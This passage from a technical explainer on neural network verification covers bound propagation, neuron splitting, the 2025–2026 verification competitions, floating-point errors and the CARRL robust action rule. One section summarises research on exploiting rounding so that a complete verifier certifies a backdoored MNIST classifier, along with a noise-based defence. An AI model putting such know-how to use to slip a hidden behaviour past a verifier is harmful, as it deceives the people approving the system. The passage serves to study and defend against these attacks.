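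In a deeper network, z is usually not a linear function of the inputs, so the condition doesn't describe a simple piece of the input set, but the multiplier still works. When the backward pass reaches the split neuron, the program adds the β term to that neuron's coefficient and continues towards the inputs. This takes little extra computation, and a graphics processor can bound many cases at the same time.

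Some cases contain no inputs. For instance, if x1 lies between −1 and −0.1, the two neurons can't both be active, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 is negative. With both multipliers equal to β, the upper bound for this case is (2 + 2β)·x1 ≤ −0.1 · (2 + 2β). Raising β lowers this bound without limit, so the search can discard the case regardless of the claim being checked.

### Choosing which neuron to split

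A poor choice of neuron can double the number of cases without improving the bound. For instance, if the example's output is changed to h1 + h2/10, its true maximum on the square is 2, and the triangles give a bound of 2.1.

Splitting on z2 lowers the bound to 2 in both cases, while splitting on z1 leaves it at 2.1, even though the first neuron's weight is ten times as large and both triangles have the same size. The bound is worst at x1 = x2 = 1, where z1 is 2, at the end of its range, and its triangle has no error. At that point z2 is 0, where its triangle is loosest, so all of the excess comes from the second neuron.

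The safest rule would be to try splitting every undecided neuron and keep the best split, but that could take thousands of bound computations per split. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two more practical rules. BaBSR uses little computation to score each neuron by an estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound, then splits the neuron with the highest score. FSB uses such scores only to make a shortlist, then tries splitting each candidate and bounds the resulting cases before choosing one. In the modified example, FSB would choose z2 if its shortlist contained both neurons. FSB is the default rule in α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN.

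According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), another verifier, Marabou, estimates each ReLU's effect on the "sum of infeasibilities", the total amount by which a candidate solution breaks the ReLU equations, and splits the neuron with the largest estimated effect. This suits a solver that searches for a consistent set of neuron values, whereas BaBSR and FSB choose splits to improve the output bound directly.

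### Cutting planes, clipping and smooth activations

A split tightens the bound by creating more cases. A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that tightens it within a case. The joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2 from the section on relaxation is one. GCP-CROWN, from 2022, adds such constraints to bound propagation with further multipliers. For any γ of at least 0, the example satisfies

y ≤ h1 + h2 + γ(2 − h1 − h2),

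and γ = 1 gives y ≤ 2 without any splits. The difficulty is finding useful constraints in a large network.

BICCOS (2024) derives them from the search. Let the variable s be 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Suppose the search has proved the claim for the case where neuron 4 is active and neuron 9 is inactive. No counterexample can have this combination, so the verifier may add s4 + (1 − s9) ≤ 1 to every other case. Real inputs may well violate this constraint, but those inputs satisfy the claim. The verifier must therefore drop the constraint when the claim changes, while h1 + h2 ≤ 2 remains valid for any claim about the same network and input set.

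A verifier can also use its bound to discard part of the input set. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, does this for α,β-CROWN. Suppose the claim is y ≤ 2.5. The example's first bound was y ≤ x1 + 2, so any counterexample must have x1 > 0.5, which rules out three quarters of the square. On the remaining strip, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the new upper lines give y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, so two bound computations prove the claim without splitting a neuron.

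The α,β-CROWN team added this method in 2025. In their tool description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), they say that it reduced both problem size and running time by over 50% on one type of control problem, verifying Lyapunov functions. These functions prove that a controlled system settles down because their value keeps falling.

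GenBaB extends the search to other nonlinear functions. A sigmoid has no natural breakpoint, so the verifier splits the range of z at a chosen value. The two lines drawn earlier around the sigmoid on the range from −2 to 2 were 0.056 apart. Splitting at 0 allows parallel lines 0.041 apart on each half, and four pieces of equal width reduce the gap to at most 0.012. Each piece is still curved, so the same neuron may need many splits, and no finite number makes the relaxation exact. *Closing the Loop* describes an FSB-like rule for choosing these splits. To save time, the rule estimates the improvement from each split using linear bounds carried directly from the candidate neuron to the inputs.

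### Integer programming and SMT solvers

Before these specialised methods, researchers often gave the whole problem to a general solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a variable s that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s and h ≤ z − l·(1 − s).

Setting s = 0 forces h to 0, and setting s = 1 forces h to equal z. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints on h and z define exactly the triangle. The solver therefore starts from the same bound of 3 on the example, and it also searches by splitting on s.

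A mixed-integer solver usually solves a linear program for each case, which can take far longer than a backward pass. This can be worth the time on a small network, because the linear program uses every constraint at its best weight and commercial solvers have cutting planes and search rules refined over decades. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN switches to a mixed-integer program for some smaller networks, after using α-CROWN to compute tight limits l and u. Tight limits leave fewer neurons that need a variable s and make the remaining triangles thinner.

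SMT solvers come from software verification. They combine logical conditions, such as "neuron 4 is active or neuron 9 is inactive", with arithmetic ones. Reluplex was an SMT solver. The main advantage of these solvers is that when a case turns out to be impossible, they identify which choices caused the conflict and record a rule against that combination, so they can skip other parts of the search where it appears.

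NeuralSAT applies this technique to networks and uses bound propagation to check whether each case is possible. BICCOS starts from branch and bound and adds inferred constraints based on a similar idea. The differences between the three approaches have narrowed, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes most modern verifiers as combining case splitting with bound propagation.

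### When to split the inputs instead

Input splitting is often better than neuron splitting for a network with few uncertain inputs and many undecided neurons. Splitting the range of one input narrows the range of every neuron that depends on it and may decide dozens of them, while a neuron split is only guaranteed to decide the neuron being split. Input splitting therefore suits ACAS Xu, which has 300 neurons but only five inputs.

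PyRAT, developed at the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks but the neurons of larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both inputs and neurons in the same search.

The choice of which input to split also matters. *Closing the Loop* describes the simplest rule, which always halves the widest range, and notes that it ignores how the network depends on each input. In the original example, the two ranges are equally wide, so this rule doesn't favor x2, even though only cuts along x2 help with interval bounds. The BaBSB rule instead estimates how much each possible cut would improve the bound, as BaBSR does for neurons.

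### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 tools in the 2026 annual verification competition, using 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 tasks in total. Six more benchmarks formed an extended track. Each team chose one of three types of Amazon machine that cost the same to rent. Ten of the 13 chose a machine with a graphics processor and 32 virtual CPUs, and the others chose one with 64 virtual CPUs and no graphics processor. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon in July.

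A tool's score on each benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, so the maximum for the regular track was 2,400. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Vibecheck was a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It combines bound propagation, integer programming and a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors.

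The scores only compare the tools with each other. The following table gives the share of tasks that each of the top four tools settled, by proof or counterexample.

| Benchmark | Uncertain inputs | Parameters | Tasks | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | up to 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
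| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16 | 1 to 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

The ACAS Xu properties originally took between seconds and days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each.

Comparing these tools with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows what splitting contributes. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the task. On the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. A standard attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, but most of the proofs take more than one round of bounds.

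On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, SuperSimple proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127 and 139. These counts exaggerate the difference between the tools, because the benchmarks' designers had removed the images that plain CROWN could certify, and SuperSimple ran without a GPU and with a limit of 100 seconds per task. Bright, a newer branch-and-bound tool that did use a GPU, proved 89 and 104 properties.

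Harder tasks remain even for small image classifiers. One 2026 benchmark uses six networks trained to be easy to certify. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. He then chose 60 tasks, including 18 that had timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 and received the full 100 points because no other tool settled more.

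The 2025 competition was smaller, with seven ranked tools, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. Kaulen and colleagues used the same points system and choice of machines. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. NeuralSAT fell to fourth place a year later, partly because penalties for wrong answers reduced its score to zero on two benchmarks.

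### Why the number of parameters is misleading

Some of the 18 VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change, so the VGG-16 result is limited evidence that verifiers can handle a network with 138 million parameters. Each filter in VGG-16's first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels, so one pixel can affect at most 576 of that layer's 3.2 million neurons. The others keep a fixed value and need no relaxation. The effect spreads in later layers, but a small change to one pixel may leave few neurons undecided even there.

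Other properties in the set allow all 150,528 colour values to change, and α,β-CROWN proved those too. Ladner and colleagues don't say how large these changes are, and a small enough ε makes almost any network easy to certify. The tools also had an average of about 20 minutes per task, compared with 100 seconds for CIFAR-100. Eighteen tasks on one network are too few to show that the tools can certify networks of this size in general.

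Two other benchmarks support this caution. One contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and six tools with sound methods settled at least 31 of its 32 tasks. The other concerns the stability of a controller for a small drone. Ladner and colleagues list its network as having 275 parameters and six inputs, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's 68 true properties. PyRAT and a tool called NNV found some counterexamples but no proofs. The time limit of about 27 seconds per task may have contributed, but the properties are also demanding because they cover whole regions of the drone's possible states instead of a small ball around one state.

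The number of undecided neurons is a better guide to difficulty, and it can change even when the network's function doesn't. For any constant c,

z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

If a neuron is always active, one can replace it with the right-hand side and choose c inside the range of z. The output stays the same, but one neuron that needed no relaxation becomes two undecided ones. The ReluSplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify by similarly turning decided neurons into undecided ones without changing the function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 of its tasks, some of which use the original networks, while NeuralSAT settled 108 and PyRAT 94.

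## Errors that can invalidate a certificate

The proofs described so far treat weights, inputs and outputs as real numbers. Computers store them in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of every operation. The network that runs therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof, and most verifiers also round in their own calculations. These rounding errors are too small to invalidate a certificate with a comfortable margin, but they may invalidate one with a margin of a millionth.

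### Rounding, order and tolerance

In real arithmetic, a neuron that adds two inputs, one at most 0.1 and the other at most 0.2, outputs at most 0.3. In double precision, the standard 64-bit format, a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 to get 0.30000000000000004, so the program can violate this bound.

Networks often run in single precision, where rounding can change the result of each operation by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. If a neuron sums 1,000 terms whose absolute values total 100, the worst-case accumulated error is about 0.006, although the actual error is usually far smaller because the rounding errors partly cancel.

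The order of the additions also matters. In double precision, 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the 2020 is lost to rounding when it is added to 10²⁰. If the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 2020. A graphics processor adds many terms in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and the software library, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input on two machines.

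A mixed-integer solver's tolerances can also invalidate a certificate. The solver usually accepts points that violate a constraint by a tiny amount, and it stops searching once its best solution and its proven bound nearly agree. If it reports that the correct class's score exceeds every other score by at least 10⁻⁷, the true minimum margin could be negative.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can systematically exploit floating-point errors. They studied MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, and two small image classifiers trained on adversarial images. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then searched the certified ball around it for an image that the network misclassified when run.

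The test covered 64 images and five ways of computing the same convolutional layers, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Of the 320 combinations, 82 produced a counterexample to a claim MIPVerify had certified. Winograd, the fastest of the convolution algorithms, rounds less accurately than the others and accounted for 32 of the 82.

These images were chosen for their tiny margins, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of ordinary certificates are wrong. Loose bounds also gave incomplete methods some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove such a small margin. Jia and Rinard could still get a false certificate from CROWN by designing the network themselves.

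Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also assumed that the attacker designs the network, as a dishonest supplier might before submitting it for approval. Their networks contain a neuron whose large inputs cancel, so rounding determines whether a small but important term survives. The rounding differs between the verifier and the running network, so the network behaves differently in each. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer with all three solvers they tried, two commercial and one open-source.

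They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. A slight change to one corner pixel makes this network shift its prediction to the next digit. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the test images were vulnerable, the same as for the clean network, but the correct figure was 100%.

### Remedies for rounding errors

A safety margin against rounding error has to come from a proven bound on that error. Jia and Rinard warn that merely certifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 guarantees nothing, since the verifier's error has no known limit and an attacker who designs the network can scale its scores at will. If rounding can change each class score by at most E, a proven lead of more than 2E is enough, though some robust inputs with smaller leads will go uncertified.

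Outward rounding allows for the verifier's own rounding errors at every step. The verifier rounds each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so with three decimals it would store 1/3 as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. This takes more computation and makes the bounds slightly wider. To cover the running network, the verifier must also allow for that network's rounding errors, which depend on how it computes each layer. Jia and Rinard note that switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision number format can invalidate the result. PyRAT's developers say in their description for the 2025 competition that it maintains floating-point soundness.

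Exact solvers avoid rounding by calculating with fractions, but this is slow, and deep learning libraries don't normally run networks in exact arithmetic. Another approach is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that every correct sum is a multiple of a known step. If the machine's error is always less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The restriction removes some freedom in training.

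Zombori and colleagues found that randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion defends against their attack with much less computation. The change left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% but disrupted the exact cancellation the switch relied on. The backdoor stopped working in about half of the altered copies. In one copy where it still worked, MIPVerify found it for 98.3% of the test images. A regulator could repeat the test with fresh noise, or approve only the altered copy. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks could get around this defence.

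### Wrong proofs are hard to notice

Ordinary programming mistakes can cause larger errors than rounding, and they can go unnoticed for years. A wrong "proven" answer is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample. On the hardest problems, where a new tool reports proofs that no other tool can produce, there may be no other results to compare them with.

In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample. These results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver, according to *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

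SoundnessBench tests for such errors with networks that have known counterexamples. It generates random inputs and, for half of them, picks a random point near the edge of the ε-ball as the counterexample. Each network is then trained towards two conflicting goals: misclassifying the planted points, but only by a small margin, and withstanding attacks everywhere else in the balls. Training on only the latest attack tended to undo the network's resistance to earlier ones, so SoundnessBench uses the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training.

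The benchmark excludes every planted case in which any of several much stronger attacks, run after training, succeeded. One of these attacks used 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. Of 260 planted counterexamples, 206 remained, across 25 of the 26 networks. The benchmark also includes inputs without a planted counterexample, so that a developer can't assume every property is false.

The networks are small, with 10 to 75 inputs, so that many tools can handle them. Zhou and colleagues gave each tool 100 seconds per problem:

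| Tool | Networks with false proofs | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 2 with average pooling | 10 of 10 | error in auto_LiRPA |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | the same 2 | 7 of 10 | error in auto_LiRPA |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | the same 2 | 10 of 10 | error in auto_LiRPA |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | the same 2 | 4 of 10 | error in auto_LiRPA |
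| Marabou, 2023 version | 1 with tanh, 2 vision transformers | 29 of 30 | unknown, possibly its use of a solver |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none | 0 | |
| PyRAT | none | 0 | |

Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its mean. The auto_LiRPA library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the windows overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed this. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both relied on the library and had the same error, so agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

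A tool can pass the benchmark because it is sound or because it fails to prove anything. For example, on the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved only a quarter of the properties without planted counterexamples, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN. The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT also didn't support the vision transformers.

Another check compares a verifier's bounds with actual runs of the network. If a faulty tool computed an upper bound of 1.8 for h1 in the example, running the network at (1, 1) would expose the error, because h1 is 2 there. This check can reveal a bug even when the tool's final answer happens to be correct. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier ACT has it built in.

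### Proofs that another program can check

A more thorough solution is for the verifier to write down its proof, so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. For the claim y ≤ 2 in the example, the proof could list the three cases from the branch-and-bound search and the inequalities to add up in each:

- If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 = 0 and h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, so y ≤ x1/2 − x2/2 + 1. Half of x1 ≤ 1 plus half of −x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
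- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, then y = x1 + x2. Adding x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, then y = 2·x1. Doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, that each inequality is valid, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, because checking a sum takes far less work than finding it. If a bug or rounding error in the verifier produces a false certificate, the certificate will fail the check.

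The main drawback of proofs is their size. A search with a million cases needs a proof with a million parts, and the verifier has to record them all. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing proof-producing tools are tied to particular verifiers, so they can't check the claims of most others. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't cover the rounding errors of the deployed network. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs for "proven" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition.

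### How the competition handles wrong answers

For now, the competition relies on penalties. A tool gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so it needs 15 right answers to make up for each mistake. Guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess has more than a 93.75% chance of being right.

When two tools give conflicting answers, the tool that reports a violation must provide a counterexample, which the competition organisers check by running the network on it. A wrong "proven" answer is therefore not penalised if no competing tool finds a counterexample.

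In 2025, rounding also affected this check. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one requiring an exact violation and one that also accepted outputs within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. The table shows the number of incorrect results in the regular track for the tools that entered in both years. The organisers count missing counterexamples as incorrect, so not all of these results are false proofs.

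| Tool | 2025, exact | 2025, within 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

The exact rule missed some contradictions. Under it, NNV got credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples on the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks of 2025, so at least 19 tasks had both a proof and a counterexample. With the tolerance, NNV lost points on 19 tasks, and its score on this benchmark fell from 100 to 0. NNV's developers had added a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these contradictions, but Kaulen and colleagues don't report whether NNV used it on these tasks.

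The 2025 competition also included 50 SoundnessBench tasks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all of them, although it had missed most of the planted counterexamples in the original study. NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs and CORA claimed 18. Both tools received full points for these proofs under the exact rule, but every one was counted as wrong under the tolerant rule.

However, a tolerance can cause a correct proof to be penalised. If the correct class always wins by at least 10⁻⁷, the property holds, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, an output that close to a violation would count as a counterexample. In 2026, the organisers therefore required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and ran every counterexample with a fixed version of the same software. A counterexample that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁴ still earned full points, but it couldn't be used to penalise another tool's proof.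 Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run also rounds its results, so the rule makes borderline decisions repeatable but doesn't establish which answer is mathematically correct.

Among the newcomers in 2026, the unfinished tool Agate had 955 incorrect results, SuperSimple had 14 and ACT had 10. α,β-CROWN had one error, and the organisers don't give its cause.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

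Even a correct proof covers only the network in the file that the verifier read. In deployment, other software prepares the inputs, and engineers often alter the network to make it faster.

Preprocessing can enlarge a disturbance before it reaches the network. Bicubic interpolation, a common way to resize images, gives some neighbouring pixels negative weights. Halfway between pixels, a standard version uses the weights −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16 along each axis. Their absolute values add up to 1.25, or about 1.56 over both axes. If every camera pixel can change by ε, a resized pixel can change by up to about 1.56ε, which a certificate for radius ε at the network's input doesn't cover. Since resizing is linear, one can add it to the network as a first layer and verify the two together.

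Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits to save memory and time. Suppose the example's output is 0.96·h1 + 0.96·h2, where h1 + h2 is at most 2. The output is then at most 1.92, and a verifier has proved that it never exceeds 1.95. If quantisation rounds both weights to 1, the output can reach 2 and the certificate no longer holds. One remedy is to verify the quantised network directly, and the other is to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. Each weight changes by 0.04, so the outputs differ by at most 0.08. Adding this to the original maximum of 1.92 proves that the quantised network's output never exceeds 2.

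When compilers translate a network into code for a particular machine, they may merge layers, reorder sums or choose another convolution algorithm. These changes leave the function the same over the real numbers but alter its rounding. Jia and Rinard recommend that sound verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Zombori and colleagues add that some hardware can group the same additions in exponentially many ways, so a fully reliable certificate would have to hold for every order the machine might use.

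## Choosing actions when observations may be wrong

A network that steers a robot has to produce an action at every step, whether or not anyone can certify that action. A verifier could check whether the action with the highest Q-value stays the same over the whole ε-ball around the observation, and flag the decision as non-robust if it doesn't. A person can look at a photo whose classification is flagged, but a robot heading for a pedestrian at 1 m/s has to turn or continue at once, and the flag doesn't indicate which is better. Everett and colleagues note that most papers on certifying classifiers don't discuss what to do when a decision is sensitive.

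Choosing actions differs from labeling images in two other ways. Wrong labels usually all count the same, while one wrong action may cause a one-second delay and another a crash. An action also affects what the agent sees next, whereas a label has no effect on the next image. Q-values help with both differences because they score each action by its immediate and later consequences. An agent can therefore compare how well each action would turn out in the worst state compatible with the observation.

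### The CARRL rule

Lütjens and colleagues turned this comparison into a method called CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning) in 2019, and Everett and colleagues extended it in 2020 and 2021. CARRL sits on top of an ordinary Q-value network, called a deep Q-network (DQN). At each step it works as follows:

1. Take the observation s and the limits ε on its error.
2. For each action a, compute a lower bound Ql(a) on the network's Q-value over the ε-ball around s, using Fast-Lin's lines and the dual-norm formula.
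3. Take the action with the highest lower bound.

The ball contains the true state as long as the error stays within ε. The method needs no retraining, and with ε = 0 it chooses the same actions as the DQN. If step 2 used the exact minimum over the ball instead of a lower bound, the method would choose what *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) calls the robust-optimal action.

The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of defence for an agent that has already been trained. The first kind tries to detect an attack and reconstruct the true state. CARRL belongs to the second kind, which uses the observation as it is and picks an action that is good enough in the worst case.

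### An example with two actions

The example network can serve as part of a Q-network. Suppose that an agent has two actions, with

- Q(a1) = 2 − y, where y is the output of the example network
- Q(a2) = −0.6 in every state.

The agent observes (0, 0), but each input may be off by up to 1, so the true state can be anywhere in the square from the first section. The observed y is 0, so Q(a1) is 2 and a DQN takes a1.

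CARRL needs a lower bound on 2 − y, which means an upper bound on y. Fast-Lin gives 3 for the whole square, so the bound for a1 is −1. The second action's Q-value is constant and its bound is exactly −0.6, so CARRL takes a2. Cutting the square into cells changes this:

| Cells | Upper bound on y | Lower bound on Q(a1) | CARRL's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | a2 |
| 2 (cut at x1 = 0) | 8/3 | −0.67 | a2 |
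| 4 | 5/2 | −0.5 | a1 |
| exact | 2 | 0 | a1 |

The true minimum of Q(a1) over the square is 0, so a1 is better than a2 in every state the agent could be in. With one or two cells, CARRL chooses a2 only because its bound is loose, and loses between 0.6 and 2.6 in Q-value. The DQN, which ignores the uncertainty, chooses a1.

A verifier that only flags actions it can't certify would have been no more useful here. With one cell, it can prove only that Q(a1) − Q(a2) is at least −0.4, so it would report the DQN's choice as "unknown" without helping the agent choose an action.

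The rule helps when the nominal choice can be wrong. If Q(a2) were 0.5, the agent could still do worse by taking a1, because Q(a1) is 0 on the whole edge x1 = 1. Both CARRL and the exact rule would take a2, while the DQN would still take a1.

### Three claims about the chosen action

Everett and colleagues make three claims about these decisions. The first concerns the robust-optimal action. If one action's Q-value is at most q somewhere in the ball and another action's Q-value is above q everywhere in the ball, the exact rule never picks the first action, because its minimum Q-value is lower. A DQN lacks this guarantee, since a wrong observation can make a terrible action look best.

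The claim doesn't automatically extend to CARRL. In the example with one cell, the value of a2 is never above −0.6 and the value of a1 always is, yet CARRL picks a2. CARRL is guaranteed to avoid such a mistake only if the computed lower bound of the better action also exceeds q.

The second claim is that CARRL picks the robust-optimal action if Ql is a strictly monotonic function of the exact minimum, with the same function for every action. The function must also be increasing, since a decreasing one would reverse the ranking. If every bound is too low by the same 0.4, the ranking stays the same. It can change when one action's bound is looser than another's, as for a1 and a2. In practice, the condition is easiest to check when each neuron stays either active or inactive throughout the ball, because the bounds are then exact.

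The third claim is the certificate. Let s0 be the true state, which the agent doesn't know, and let a** be the action with the highest Q-value there. Let Qu(a) be an upper bound on the Q-value of a over the ball, computed in the same way as Ql(a). Then the action a that CARRL takes satisfies

0 ≤ Q(s0, a**) − Q(s0, a) ≤ max Qu − Ql(a),

where the maximum is over all actions. The left-hand inequality holds because a** is the best action at s0. For the right-hand one, s0 lies in the ball, so both bounds apply to it. Therefore Q(s0, a**) is at most Qu(a**), which is at most the highest upper bound, and Q(s0, a) is at least Ql(a). Subtracting the second from the first proves the claim.

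This proof doesn't depend on how the agent chose a, so the same formula certifies any action, including the DQN's. CARRL's choice has the smallest certificate because it has the largest Ql and the first term is the same for every action.

The certificate can be very loose, though. With one cell, Fast-Lin bounds Q(a1) between −1 and 3. CARRL takes a2 and certifies that its value is at most 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 below the best action's, when the true gap is at most 2.6. With four cells, CARRL takes a1, which is the best action in every possible state, so the true gap is 0. But the bounds on Q(a1) are now −0.5 and 2.5, so the certified gap is 3. Even exact bounds would give 2, because the formula compares a1 in its best state with a1 in its worst state, and the agent can't be in both at once.

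Bounding the difference between two actions' Q-values avoids this, as it does for a classifier's scores. In the example, Q(a2) − Q(a1) = y − 2.6. One cell is enough to show that this difference is at most 0.4, so the Q-value of a1 is at most 0.4 below that of a2. With four cells the difference is at most −0.1, which proves that a1 is the best action everywhere in the ball. With 11 actions, this method requires bounding ten differences for the chosen action alone, or 110 to cover every possible choice.

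Lütjens and colleagues called their work the first formulation of robustness certification for deep reinforcement learning, and Everett and colleagues called theirs the first for "certifiably robust" deep RL. These claims depend on what they mean by a certificate. They call a network verified robust at an input if no allowed error changes its decision, and they use "certificate" for information that bounds how good a solution is, such as the sub-optimality bound. If the word is used more broadly, it is less clear that they were first. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Mirman and colleagues, 2019), which combines Q-networks with provably robust training, appeared within two days of when CARRL was presented at a conference on 1 November 2019.

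### Gaussian noise

Gaussian noise has no hard limit, so Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation from the sensor's data sheet. The worst case is then taken over a range that covers about 95% of readings.

This figure applies to one number at one moment. If a position has two coordinates with independent errors, both are within 2σ only 91% of the time, and with four components the figure is 83%. Over a run of 100 steps, the probability that independent readings of a single number all stay within 2σ is less than 1%. To cover both coordinates for 100 steps with 95% probability, ε would have to be about 3.7σ, which would loosen the bounds.

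When a reading falls outside the ball, the certificate for that step no longer applies, and the agent can't tell. An occasional reading like this won't necessarily cause an accident.

### Penalising sensitivity, and networks without Q-values

Everett and colleagues also describe a version of the rule that penalizes unpredictable actions. Each action's score is its worst Q-value minus λ times the width of its Q-value range over the ball. With λ = 0 this is the original rule, and with a very large λ the agent ignores reward and takes the action whose Q-value varies least over the ball. In the example with exact bounds, a1's Q-value ranges from 0 to 2, so its score is −2λ. Once λ exceeds 0.3, the agent switches to a2 because its result is easier to predict, even though a2 is worse in every state.

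Some reinforcement learning methods train a policy directly, with a network that outputs a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. CARRL can bound these scores from below in the same way, but the scores are harder to interpret than Q-values. Adding the same function of the state to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change which action has the highest worst-case score, so two networks with identical behaviour could lead CARRL to different actions. Q-values don't have this problem because they estimate a definite quantity.

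### Avoiding a pedestrian and balancing a pole

The main test simulated an agent crossing the path of a second agent, which represents a pedestrian. The first agent moves at a constant 1 m/s and chooses among 11 changes of heading between −30° and 30°. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, −0.25 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Everett and colleagues trained a DQN with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on perfect observations, then added errors only to the second agent's measured position.

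The errors were either uniform noise or an attack that uses the network's gradient to move the observed position by the full allowed distance, in a direction that makes the actually worst action look good. Each result is an average over 500 runs.

Under both types of error, the DQN collided more often as the errors grew. CARRL collided less often as ε increased. Fewer collisions also raised its reward until ε reached about 0.1 m, but the reward fell steeply beyond about 0.2 m. In the 2019 experiments, CARRL lost only a little reward when the observations were exact. The best ε grew with the strength of the attack but followed the strength of uniform noise less closely, probably because the attack always moves the observation to the edge of the ball and noise usually doesn't.

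The second task is cartpole, a standard test in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The reward is the number of steps until the pole leans more than 12°, up to 200. The network had only two layers of four neurons. It scored 200 with exact observations and 105 when an attack could change each of the four inputs by 0.075, which is about 4° for the pole's angle. With ε = 0.1, CARRL brought the score under this attack back to 200.

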